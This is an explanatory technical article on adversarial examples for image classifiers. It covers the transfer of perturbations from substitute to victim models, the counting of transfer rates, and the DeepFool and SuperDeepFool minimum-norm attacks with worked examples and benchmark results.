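# Transfer of adversarial examples from substitute models to victim models, and the DeepFool method

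## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, such as a photograph, that someone has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it but a person would still label it the same way. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies the use of such inputs as evasion, in which the attacker changes the input but not the trained model. Adversarial examples made for one model often also mislead a separately trained model, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a model (the victim) can make examples using a different model (the substitute) and send them to the victim. Many papers call the substitute a "surrogate" and the victim a "target" or "oracle".

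### A small image classifier

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked through about the simplest case there is, a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Each is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so an image is a list x of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. A classifier f takes such a list and returns a label. This one computes a raw score for each label, the logit, and returns the label with the higher score. Because the model is linear, the difference between its two logits is a weighted sum of the pixels:

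$$g(x) = z_7(x) - z_3(x) = w^\top x + b$$

Here w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. The logistic function σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns g into a probability that the image is a 7.

The decision boundary is the set of images where the two logits are equal, so g(x) = 0. For this classifier, it is a flat surface in 784-dimensional space. A classifier for all ten digits has ten logits, and its boundary lies wherever the two highest are equal. In a neural network, the logits are not linear in the pixels, so the boundary bends.

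Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. When the image is a 7, the loss here is log(1 + e^(−g(x))). An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel, that measure how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. For a 7, the gradient equals −σ(−g(x))·w, so each entry has the opposite sign to the pixel's weight.

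The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.25 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.25 and an l2 norm of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Both norms roughly approximate how noticeable a perturbation is to a person.

### Two attack problems

An attacker may look for the smallest perturbation δ that alters the label:

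$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{784}$$

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They posed the minimal-perturbation problem in a targeted form, which requires one chosen wrong label rather than any wrong label. Exact solutions are hard to compute for neural networks, so they approximated them with a general-purpose optimiser that traded the length of the perturbation against the loss for the chosen label. DeepFool is a later method for approximating the minimal perturbation.

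The alternative is to fix a budget ε in advance and make the model as wrong as possible within it, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y)$$

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues answers this with a single step, in which every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

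$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

For the linear classifier the method is exact. The step lowers g for a 7 by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. If the weights average 0.05 in size (an invented figure) and ε = 0.25, g drops by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. That is enough to take an image from a 99.9% probability of being a 7 to about 5%, although no pixel changes by more than a quarter of its range. In the experiment, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25.

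In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

The projection Π resets any pixel that exceeds the budget to the nearest permitted value. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Iterating can raise the error rate well above that of a single step. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured error rates of 63 to 69% for the single-step fast gradient sign method and above 99% for an iterated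 attack aimed at the label to which the model gave the lowest probability.

A minimal perturbation moves an input just past the decision boundary of the model it was computed on. A fixed-budget attack keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, so it may move the input far beyond that boundary.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the victim's parameters and computes gradients directly. All other attackers are called "black-box", and their situations differ a good deal. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can send queries (inputs whose outputs the attacker observes) before the final attempt, what the victim returns, and what data the attacker starts with.

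An attacker who can see the probability of every label can estimate the gradient by slightly brightening one pixel in an image of a 7, querying the model again, and noting how much the probability of "7" changes. The simplest version of this takes one query per pixel, or 784 for one gradient of the small classifier, and much of the research has looked for ways to use fewer queries. Some services return scores for only the top few labels.

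Other models return only a label. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that label unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing about the slope. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), instead follows the decision boundary by trying small random moves and keeping those that leave the image misclassified. On standard vision tasks, its perturbations were about as small as those of gradient-based attacks.

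In the hardest setting, the attacker cannot query the victim at all and has to rely on transfer. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who wants to get past a victim's detector but cannot test files on it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker has full access to one or more substitutes but cannot query the victim while generating the examples.

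To train a substitute, the attacker may send images to the victim and use its answers as labels, which is a form of model extraction (also known as model stealing), or may use similar data without contacting the victim. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, allows for both. In its account, the attacker collects data from a source like the victim's and may or may not get the victim's decisions as labels. If the victim misclassifies slanted 7s as 3s, a substitute trained on its answers will tend to learn the same mistake, while there is no particular reason to expect this of one trained on correctly labelled digits. However, queries cost money, run into rate limits and may arouse suspicion.

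Some cases fall in between. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) considers a victim trained on a mixture of public and private data, where the attacker can reproduce only the public part. An attacker may also use queries to train the substitute but none afterwards, so "no queries" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the stage.

### The first observations of transfer

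Szegedy and colleagues trained six models on MNIST: three linear classifiers that differed in how strongly training penalised large weights, two small neural networks, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input). For each model, they perturbed the training images by close to the minimum needed for the model to misclassify every one, then gave the perturbed images to the other five models. They measured the size of a perturbation as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for these images is the l2 norm divided by 28.

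Examples made for the network with 200 units in each hidden layer had an average perturbation size of 0.065, and the 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of them. The 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of the examples made for the 100-unit network. Both networks had correctly classified all the unperturbed training images, so the perturbations caused all of these errors. The most heavily penalised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but this is weak evidence of transfer because it had also misclassified 21.2% of the unperturbed training images.

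They then tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves, trained networks of the same design on each half, and perturbed test images. With perturbations of near-minimal size, about 0.06, examples made on one network produced error rates of 5.9% and 8.2% on the other, depending on which network they were made on. The networks' error on clean test images was 2.0 to 2.1%, and random noise of the same size raised it to no more than 2.4%. So the perturbations transferred, but they raised the error rate by only about four to six percentage points.

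When Szegedy and colleagues lengthened the same perturbations to a size of 0.1, the error rates between networks trained on different halves of the data rose to 43% and 27%, while random noise of that size still gave under 3%. Between one of these networks and a third, which had a different shape but was trained on the same half, the error rates were 96% and 98%. The paper gives the average increase in perturbation size as 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two thirds. The overshoot is the factor by which an attacker lengthens a perturbation beyond the point where it reaches the substitute's boundary, and here it was roughly 1.6 to 1.7. These were small networks on an easy dataset, so the percentages should not be applied to other models.

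### Counting a transfer rate

A transfer rate is the share of examples crafted on the substitute that the victim misclassifies. Papers differ over which examples to include in the denominator, and the choice can change the rate substantially.

Suppose a substitute model and a victim model both classify images of the ten digits. On 100 original images, the substitute labels all 100 correctly and the victim labels 90 correctly. The attacker then uses the substitute to perturb every image. The perturbed images fool the substitute in 60 cases, including 54 of the 90 that the victim had labelled correctly. The victim now mislabels 40 images: the 10 it had already mislabelled, 27 of those 54, and 3 others that did not fool the substitute.

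| Images in the denominator | Number | Victim's errors among them | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All perturbed images | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Images both models labelled correctly before the attack | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| Perturbed images that fool the substitute | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Images both models labelled correctly before, and that then fool the substitute | 54 | 27 | 50% |

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide the victim's errors by the number of all adversarial examples. This gives the victim's total error rate under attack, which includes mistakes the victim would have made anyway. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, avoided this problem by testing only on 100 images that all five of their models classified correctly. *What Makes Adversarial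 Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* requires only that the victim classified the image correctly before the attack. In the worked example, this leaves the same 90 images because the substitute made no errors of its own.

Counting only examples that fool the substitute corresponds to an attacker who tests each one on the substitute before sending it to the victim. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) favours this kind of conditional rate because a joint rate, the share of all images on which the attack succeeds against both models, also depends on how accurate the models are and how well the attack works on the substitute. In the example, the joint rate would be 27%.

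Kurakin and colleagues counted transfer in two ways for the same experiment, which used two copies of the Inception v3 image classifier trained from different random starting weights. Among only the examples that fooled the substitute, the fast gradient sign method transferred at 56%, its plain iterated form at 46% and the iterated least-likely-label attack at 13%. Over all 1,000 images, the figures were 52%, 51% and 32%. The rise from 13% to 32% comes mostly from errors the victim makes without any attack, since a normally trained Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet images and the count over all images includes those errors. The gap between the one-step method and its plain iterated form nearly closes because the iterated form produced a higher error rate on the substitute, 78% against 65%. More of its examples fooled the substitute, which made up for the smaller share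 of them that transferred.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) uses another definition, in which an adversarial example transfers if the perturbation changes the victim's label, whether or not the original label was right. In the worked example, the 10 images that the victim misclassified before perturbation would count as transfers only if the perturbation changed the victim's labels for them.

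All of these rates are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted rate counts only the label the attacker chose. Suppose the attacker aimed each perturbation at a particular digit, and the victim had labelled 90 of the original images correctly. If it mislabels 30 of those images once they are perturbed, 9 of them as the chosen digit, the untargeted rate is 33% and the targeted rate is 10%. With only two classes, as for the 3s and 7s, the two rates are the same. Liu and colleagues report untargeted transfer as the victim's remaining accuracy, where lower means better transfer, and targeted transfer as a "matching rate", where higher means better transfer.

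A low transfer rate may also mean that the victim is hard to fool by any method. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) therefore divides the transfer rate by the rate that the same attack achieves with full access to the victim. If the attack succeeds on 50% of the images with full access, a transfer rate of 40% becomes 0.8.

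## How does DeepFool find a small perturbation, and how close is it to the smallest?

DeepFool is a white-box method for approximating the smallest perturbation that changes a model's label for an input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed it because existing methods were either slow or imprecise. The optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used needed seconds per image even on small networks, and the fast gradient sign method took one step of a fixed size. DeepFool approximates the model as linear near the input, finds the shortest route to the approximation's decision boundary, moves there, and repeats until the label changes.

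### Two classes and a flat boundary

For a linear two-class model, such as the classifier of 3s and 7s, an exact formula gives the answer. A perturbation r reaches the decision boundary when it brings the logit difference g(x) = wᵀx + b to zero, which means wᵀr = −g(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, wᵀr can be no larger in size than ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂. Every perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has a length of at least |g(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the one parallel to w has exactly that length:

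$$r = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

This is the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary. If every weight in the digit classifier again has magnitude 0.05, then ‖w‖₂ = 0.05 × √784 = 1.4. An image with a 99.9% probability of being a 7 has g(x) ≈ 6.9, so it lies 6.9/1.4 ≈ 4.9 from the boundary. The fast gradient sign step with ε = 0.25 has length 7, so it would carry the image well past the boundary.

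### Several classes

With more than two classes, the attacker can push x into the region of any other class. Let c be the label the model gives to x. For every other class k, let g_k(x) = z_k(x) − z_c(x), which is negative as long as k scores lower than c, and let w_k be the gradient of g_k. In a linear model, each equation g_k(x) = 0 describes a flat surface at a distance of |g_k(x)|/‖w_k‖₂ from x. These surfaces bound the region labelled c, a polyhedron. The minimal perturbation leads straight to the nearest surface, since any surface in the way would be nearer still.

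The nearest class need not be the runner-up by logit. Take an input with two components and a model with three classes. Class A trails the current label by 2, and the gradient of its logit minus that of the current label is (1, 0), which has length 1. Class B trails by 3, and its gradient difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. The distance to A is 2/1 = 2 and the distance to B is 3/5 = 0.6. B starts further behind, but it gains on the current label five times as fast per unit of distance. DeepFool therefore moves towards B:

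$$r = \frac{3}{5^2}\,(3,4) = (0.36,\ 0.48)$$

This step has length 0.6 and closes B's gap exactly, since 3 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.48 = 3. Class A still trails by 1.64.

### The algorithm for a network

A network's logits are not linear in the input, so DeepFool recomputes the linear approximation after every step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the multi-class procedure as follows:

1. Set x₀ = x and record the model's label c for it.
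2. For every class k other than c, compute the gap g_k(x_i) = z_k(x_i) − z_c(x_i) and the gradient difference w_k = ∇z_k(x_i) − ∇z_c(x_i) at the current point x_i.
3. Choose the class l with the smallest estimated distance |g_l(x_i)|/‖w_l‖₂.
4. Compute the step r_i = (|g_l(x_i)|/‖w_l‖₂²) w_l.
5. Move to x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i.
6. If the model still returns c, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and add up the steps to get r.

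The label c stays fixed, but the class l may differ between steps as the point moves and the slopes change.

Each step aims for a point where two classes tie, so the procedure can converge to the boundary without crossing it. To cross it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied the total perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, therefore writes the finished example as x + 1.02r. This overshoot of 1.02 is far smaller than the 1.6 to 1.7 in Szegedy and colleagues' transfer experiments. In the three-class example, it lengthens the perturbation from 0.6 to 0.612 and puts B ahead by 0.06.

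Step 2 takes the most computation because it needs a gradient for every class. For a model with 1,000 classes, implementations usually test only the classes with the highest logits. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a version in which the user sets how many classes to test, the maximum number of iterations, and a termination criterion that guards against vanishing updates.

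The CleverHans version is untargeted only. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a targeted variant that moves towards one chosen class at every step instead of the nearest. A targeted attack has to put the chosen class ahead of every other class, and a tie with the original label does not guarantee this. If A is the target in the three-class example, the step to the surface where A ties with the current label is (2, 0), but B's logit there is 3 higher than both of the others, so the model returns B.

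For perturbations measured in another norm l_p, the distance in step 3 uses the dual norm l_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz in the derivation. For l-infinity, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, and the step becomes:

$$r_i = \frac{|g_l(x_i)|}{\|w_l\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_l)$$

In the example, the distance is then 2/1 = 2 for A and 3/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.43 for B. The l-infinity version of DeepFool changes both components by 0.43, whereas the l2 version changed one by 0.36 and the other by 0.48. The l-infinity step goes in the same direction as a fast gradient sign step on the difference between the two logits, but DeepFool computes the step's length from that difference and does not need a budget.

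With a single input variable, DeepFool's step is Newton's method for solving g(x) = 0, which follows the tangent line to the point where it crosses zero. An image has many variables but the boundary is defined by only one equation, so infinitely many steps would solve the linearised equation. DeepFool takes the shortest of these steps, as does the normal flow method, a generalisation of Newton's method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the two-class version is also gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size.

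### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on two networks that classified MNIST digits, two that classified CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes), and two pre-trained ImageNet classifiers. For each image they divided the l2 norm of the perturbation by that of the image, then averaged this ratio over the test set. They compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and, except on ImageNet, with the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues.

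| Network and data | DeepFool: relative size, time per image | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20, 110 ms | 1.0, 20 ms | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11, 50 ms | 0.39, 10 ms | 0.12, over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023, 1,100 ms | 0.12, 180 ms | 0.024, over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030, 220 ms | 0.13, 50 ms | 0.039, over 7 s |
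| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027, 510 ms | 0.035, 50 ms | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019, 800 ms | 0.047, 80 ms | – |

The ImageNet times were measured on a GPU, and the others on a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration. DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps. On the two ImageNet networks, it changed the label with a perturbation about 0.2 to 0.3% as long as the image, which is 13 to 25 times shorter than the fast gradient sign perturbations.

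That last comparison favors DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount and so does not try to keep the l2 norm low. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one ε for all images, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them, so most images received a larger change than they needed. In l-infinity, DeepFool's perturbations on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were still smaller, but only by a factor of roughly two to three (0.015 against 0.028 for LeNet on CIFAR-10, and 0.008 against 0.024 for Network in Network).

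The comparison with Szegedy and colleagues' optimiser is more direct, because both methods seek a short l2 perturbation. DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter and took a small fraction of the time to compute. This speed made it practical to measure the robustness of large networks over a whole dataset. The comparisons did not establish how close DeepFool came to the true minimum, since neither competing method was exact. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described the algorithm as greedy and gave no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation, though they believed its results were good approximations.

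### How it can miss the minimum

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, however far that point is beyond the boundary. For example, take a model with a single input variable, let g(x) = 4 − x², and start from x = 1, where g is 3 and its slope is −2. The tangent line reaches zero after a step of 3/2, so DeepFool moves to x = 2.5. Since g(2.5) = −2.25, the label has changed and DeepFool stops. The perturbation is 1.5, or 1.53 after the overshoot, but the nearest boundary point is at x = 2, so 1 would have been enough. Newton's method would continue from 2.5 to 2.05 and then to 2.0006.

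With two or more variables, the direction can be wrong as well. For example, let g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₁x₂ and start from the origin, where g = 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0). DeepFool steps to (1, 0), which is on the boundary at a distance of 1. The nearest boundary point is about (0.72, 0.38), at a distance of 0.82. DeepFool misses it because x₂ has no effect on g when x₁ = 0, so the gradient at the origin doesn't reflect that increasing x₂ would help once x₁ is positive.

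*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tests for these two kinds of error. A minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary and is orthogonal to it at that point. The example with 4 − x² fails the boundary test. The point (1, 0) passes it but fails the orthogonality test, because the gradient there is (−1, −1) and the perturbation makes an angle of 45° with it.

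Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied the boundary test to a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 by multiplying DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 images by a factor γ below 1. If the perturbations had been minimal, even a slight shortening would have restored the original labels. But the share of images that fooled the network dropped sharply only when γ was near 0.9, so a typical perturbation could have been about a tenth shorter even without changing direction.

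The orthogonality test measures the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image, which is 1 for a perfect match. DeepFool's cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 (an angle of about 82°) on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a larger network of a similar type. On these deeper networks, the perturbation's direction was a much larger source of error than its extra length.

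### SuperDeepFool's projection step

SuperDeepFool is a modification that corrects the direction. It first runs DeepFool from the original image x₀ until the label changes at some point x̃. It then computes w, the gradient at x̃ of the new label's logit minus that of the original label, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to w:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x}-x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

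If this returns the image to its original label, the procedure runs DeepFool again from the new point and projects again.

In the two-variable example, DeepFool's first result is (1, 0). Projecting it onto the gradient direction at that point gives (0.5, 0.5), where g = 0.25, so it is back on the original side of the boundary. One DeepFool step from there leads to (0.65, 0.55), just across the boundary at a distance of 0.85. A second round of projection and stepping leads to (0.758, 0.319), at a distance of 0.823. The minimum is 0.818, so the two rounds remove nearly all of the original error of 0.18. These figures leave out the 1.02 overshoot.

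A projection can only shorten the perturbation, since it multiplies the length by the cosine of the angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that repeating the projection alone leads either to a perturbation parallel to the gradient or to no perturbation. DeepFool's steps are therefore needed to bring the point back to the boundary. They come before the projection because the gradient close to the boundary points in nearly the same direction as it does at the nearest boundary point, which makes a projection there more reliable than one made far away.

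They also give conditions under which DeepFool's own steps converge to the boundary of a two-class model if they continue. The gradient must change by at most β per unit of distance, its length must stay above some positive number ζ, and a boundary point must lie close enough to the start. A step of length s cancels the linear part of g, leaving at most βs²/2. The length of the next step is that remainder divided by the length of the gradient, so it is at most βs²/(2ζ). If s is less than 2ζ/β, each step is shorter than the last, and the steps soon become very short.

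The paper states the closeness condition as ε < (ζ/β)², where ε is the radius of a ball around the input that contains a boundary point. The constants in its proof do not fully match this condition, and the argument above suggests a limit proportional to ζ/β. Many networks also do not strictly satisfy the smoothness condition because they use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so their gradient jumps at zero. Even when the conditions hold, they guarantee only that the steps reach the boundary, and the point they reach may be far from the boundary point nearest the input.

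A perturbation can pass both tests without being minimal. With g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂², DeepFool moves from the origin to (1, 0), which is on the boundary, and the perturbation is orthogonal to the boundary there. SuperDeepFool's projection would not move this point. But the boundary curves back towards the origin on either side, and the points (0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, −0.71) on it are only 0.87 from the origin.

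On CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared several ways of alternating DeepFool steps with projections. DeepFool alone had a median l2 perturbation of 0.15 and used 14 gradient computations. One DeepFool step followed by one projection reduced the median to 0.13 with 22 gradient computations, but using three projections per step raised it to 0.14. Three DeepFool steps before each projection gave 0.11 with 30 gradient computations. The best version, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes and then projects once. Its median perturbation was 0.10, a third smaller than DeepFool's, and it used 32 gradient computations, a little over twice as many.

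It also raised the cosine from 0.14 to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on WRN-28-10. But a cosine of 0.80 is still an angle of 37°, so many of its perturbations were probably not minimal.

A line search can easily remove some of DeepFool's excess length without changing the perturbation's direction. It tries shorter versions of the finished perturbation and keeps the shortest that still changes the label. On an undefended WRN-28-10, this reduced DeepFool's median length from 0.19 to 0.16 and SuperDeepFool's from 0.10 to 0.09. Elsewhere in the paper, DeepFool's median on the same kind of network is 0.26. The ratio between the two methods therefore depends on the set-up, although SuperDeepFool finds smaller perturbations in every comparison.

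### Later minimum-norm attacks

Several other attacks seek the same minimum, and they differ mainly in how they balance a short perturbation against a wrong label.

The Carlini and Wagner attack folds both aims into one function and minimises it with a general-purpose optimiser. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, writes the function in this form, with h in place of its own symbol for the second term:

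$$\|x - x^{adv}\|_p + c\cdot h(x^{adv})$$

The first term is the size of the perturbation, and h is a penalty that falls as the model gets closer to predicting a wrong label. If c is too small, the optimiser finds a perturbation too small to change the label, and if c is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore runs the whole optimisation several times to find a good value of c, which takes a lot of computation.

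The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) is the method most similar to DeepFool, as both project onto a linear approximation of the boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) lists the differences. DeepFool ignores the permitted range of pixel values during the projection and clips the result afterwards, while FAB accounts for the range in the projection itself. FAB also pulls each step towards the original image, moves back towards it after finding a misclassified point, searches along the final segment, and can restart from other points. In an ablation study, each of these additions improved the results.

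DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, takes only the direction of each step from the gradient and controls the length of the perturbation separately. It keeps the perturbed image on a sphere around the original, shrinking the sphere when the model misclassifies the image and enlarging it otherwise. FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, extends this idea to other norms. ALMA treats misclassification as a constraint and adjusts the weight on that constraint as it runs, using an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for constrained optimisation.

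Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran all of these against an undefended WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one undefended and one adversarially trained (trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool). Each cell gives the median l2 perturbation, followed by the average number of gradient computations per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
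|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

DeepFool needed the least computation of any attack in every column and had the longest perturbations. On the undefended ImageNet network, its median perturbation was about three times as long as those of the best attacks. FAB, FMN, ALMA and SuperDeepFool find perturbations of similar length, so SuperDeepFool's main advantage is that it needs less computation. SuperDeepFool did not always find the shortest perturbation. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, ALMA reached a median of 1.26 with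 1,000 gradients and SuperDeepFool reached 1.37 with 52. DeepFool's median there was 5.31, and it failed to change the label on 6.6% of the images.

### Independent comparisons

SuperDeepFool's developers, one of whom had also developed DeepFool, made these measurements themselves. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a large independent comparison that included DeepFool but not SuperDeepFool. It tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute gradients.

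The true minimum is unknown for networks of this size, so Cinà and colleagues instead used the shortest perturbation that any of the attacks had found for each image. They measured how quickly the model's accuracy falls as each attack is allowed larger perturbations, and scored the attack by comparing this with the fall under the best-known perturbations. Scores range from 0%, for an attack that never succeeds within the largest best-known distance, to 100%, for one that always matches the best known.

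The score is not a ratio of lengths. Suppose the best-known perturbations for two images have lengths 1 and 2, and an attack finds perturbations 1.5 times as long, with lengths 1.5 and 3. The score caps lengths at the largest best-known distance, which is 2, so the 3 counts as 2. The average is then (1.5 + 2)/2 = 1.75 for the attack and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for the best known, which gives a score of (2 − 1.75)/(2 − 1.5) = 50%.

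For l2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, the average score was 92.9% for DDN and 90.8% for FMN. DeepFool scored 40.6% in its better-scoring library version and 32.3% in another, which put both among the five lowest-ranked entries. The 40.6% is an average over very different results:

| CIFAR-10 model | DeepFool | DDN |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended WRN-28-10 | 67.2% | 98.0% |
| Certified defence | 57.6% | 88.7% |
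| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 27.1% | 97.9% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 0.9% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training with extra generated data | 50.0% | 96.6% |

Without the gradient-obscuring defence, DeepFool's average would be about 50%. DeepFool changed the label on every image against that defence, so its score of 0.9% means that the perturbations were far too long. FAB, which relies on the same kind of linear approximation, scored below 2% on this model. This is probably because both attacks use the gradient's size to set the step length, so a misleadingly small gradient produces an enormous step. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise make the step size independent of the gradient's size.

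DeepFool's strength in the benchmark was again its speed. On the undefended model, it needed about 80 forward and 80 backward passes, while DDN needed 1,000 of each, and it took about a twelfth of DDN's time. The lower-scoring library version of DeepFool used all 2,000 allowed passes on the same model, with about five backward passes for every forward one, and scored 47.9%. A published DeepFool result can therefore depend on the library used.

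In the benchmark, Cinà and colleagues reduced the Carlini and Wagner attack's default number of steps to fit the allowance, and its best version still scored 96.0% on the undefended model. The 90,000 gradients in Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' comparison therefore reflect the settings they used more than what the attack needs on an ordinary network.

DeepFool's error varies so much between models that it is risky to use its distances to compare their robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. With pooling, the median distance to the boundary rose from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool. The other attacks also showed much smaller increases than DeepFool did. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had raised the same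 objection to the fast gradient sign method in 2015, showing that its imprecise distances gave a misleading picture of how robustness changed during training.

### Comparison with the exact minimum

Any perturbation that changes the label gives an upper bound on the length of the smallest one, but no lower bound. Exact solvers are practical only for very small networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that for networks of rectified linear units it is NP-complete to decide whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

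Marro and Lombardi then computed the exact minimum l-infinity perturbation for about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Even for networks this small, the whole process, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours, and they left out the 12 to 16% of examples for which the solver did not establish an optimum. They compared these minima with the smallest perturbation found by any of seven fast methods, including DeepFool, the Carlini and Wagner attack, projected gradient descent and random noise.

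The pool's perturbations were on average 4.1% longer than the exact minimum on MNIST and 2.2% longer on CIFAR-10. The error was highly predictable, since a straight-line fit from the pool's distance to the exact one explained more than 99% of the variation. These figures are for all seven methods together, so they do not show how close DeepFool comes by itself. Marro and Lombardi judged that DeepFool was not the strongest of the attacks but gave adequate results after very few calls to the model. The networks were far smaller and less accurate than those in *AttackBench*, with undefended accuracy on CIFAR-10 of only 48 to 56%, so the attacks may not come as close to the minimum on larger networks.

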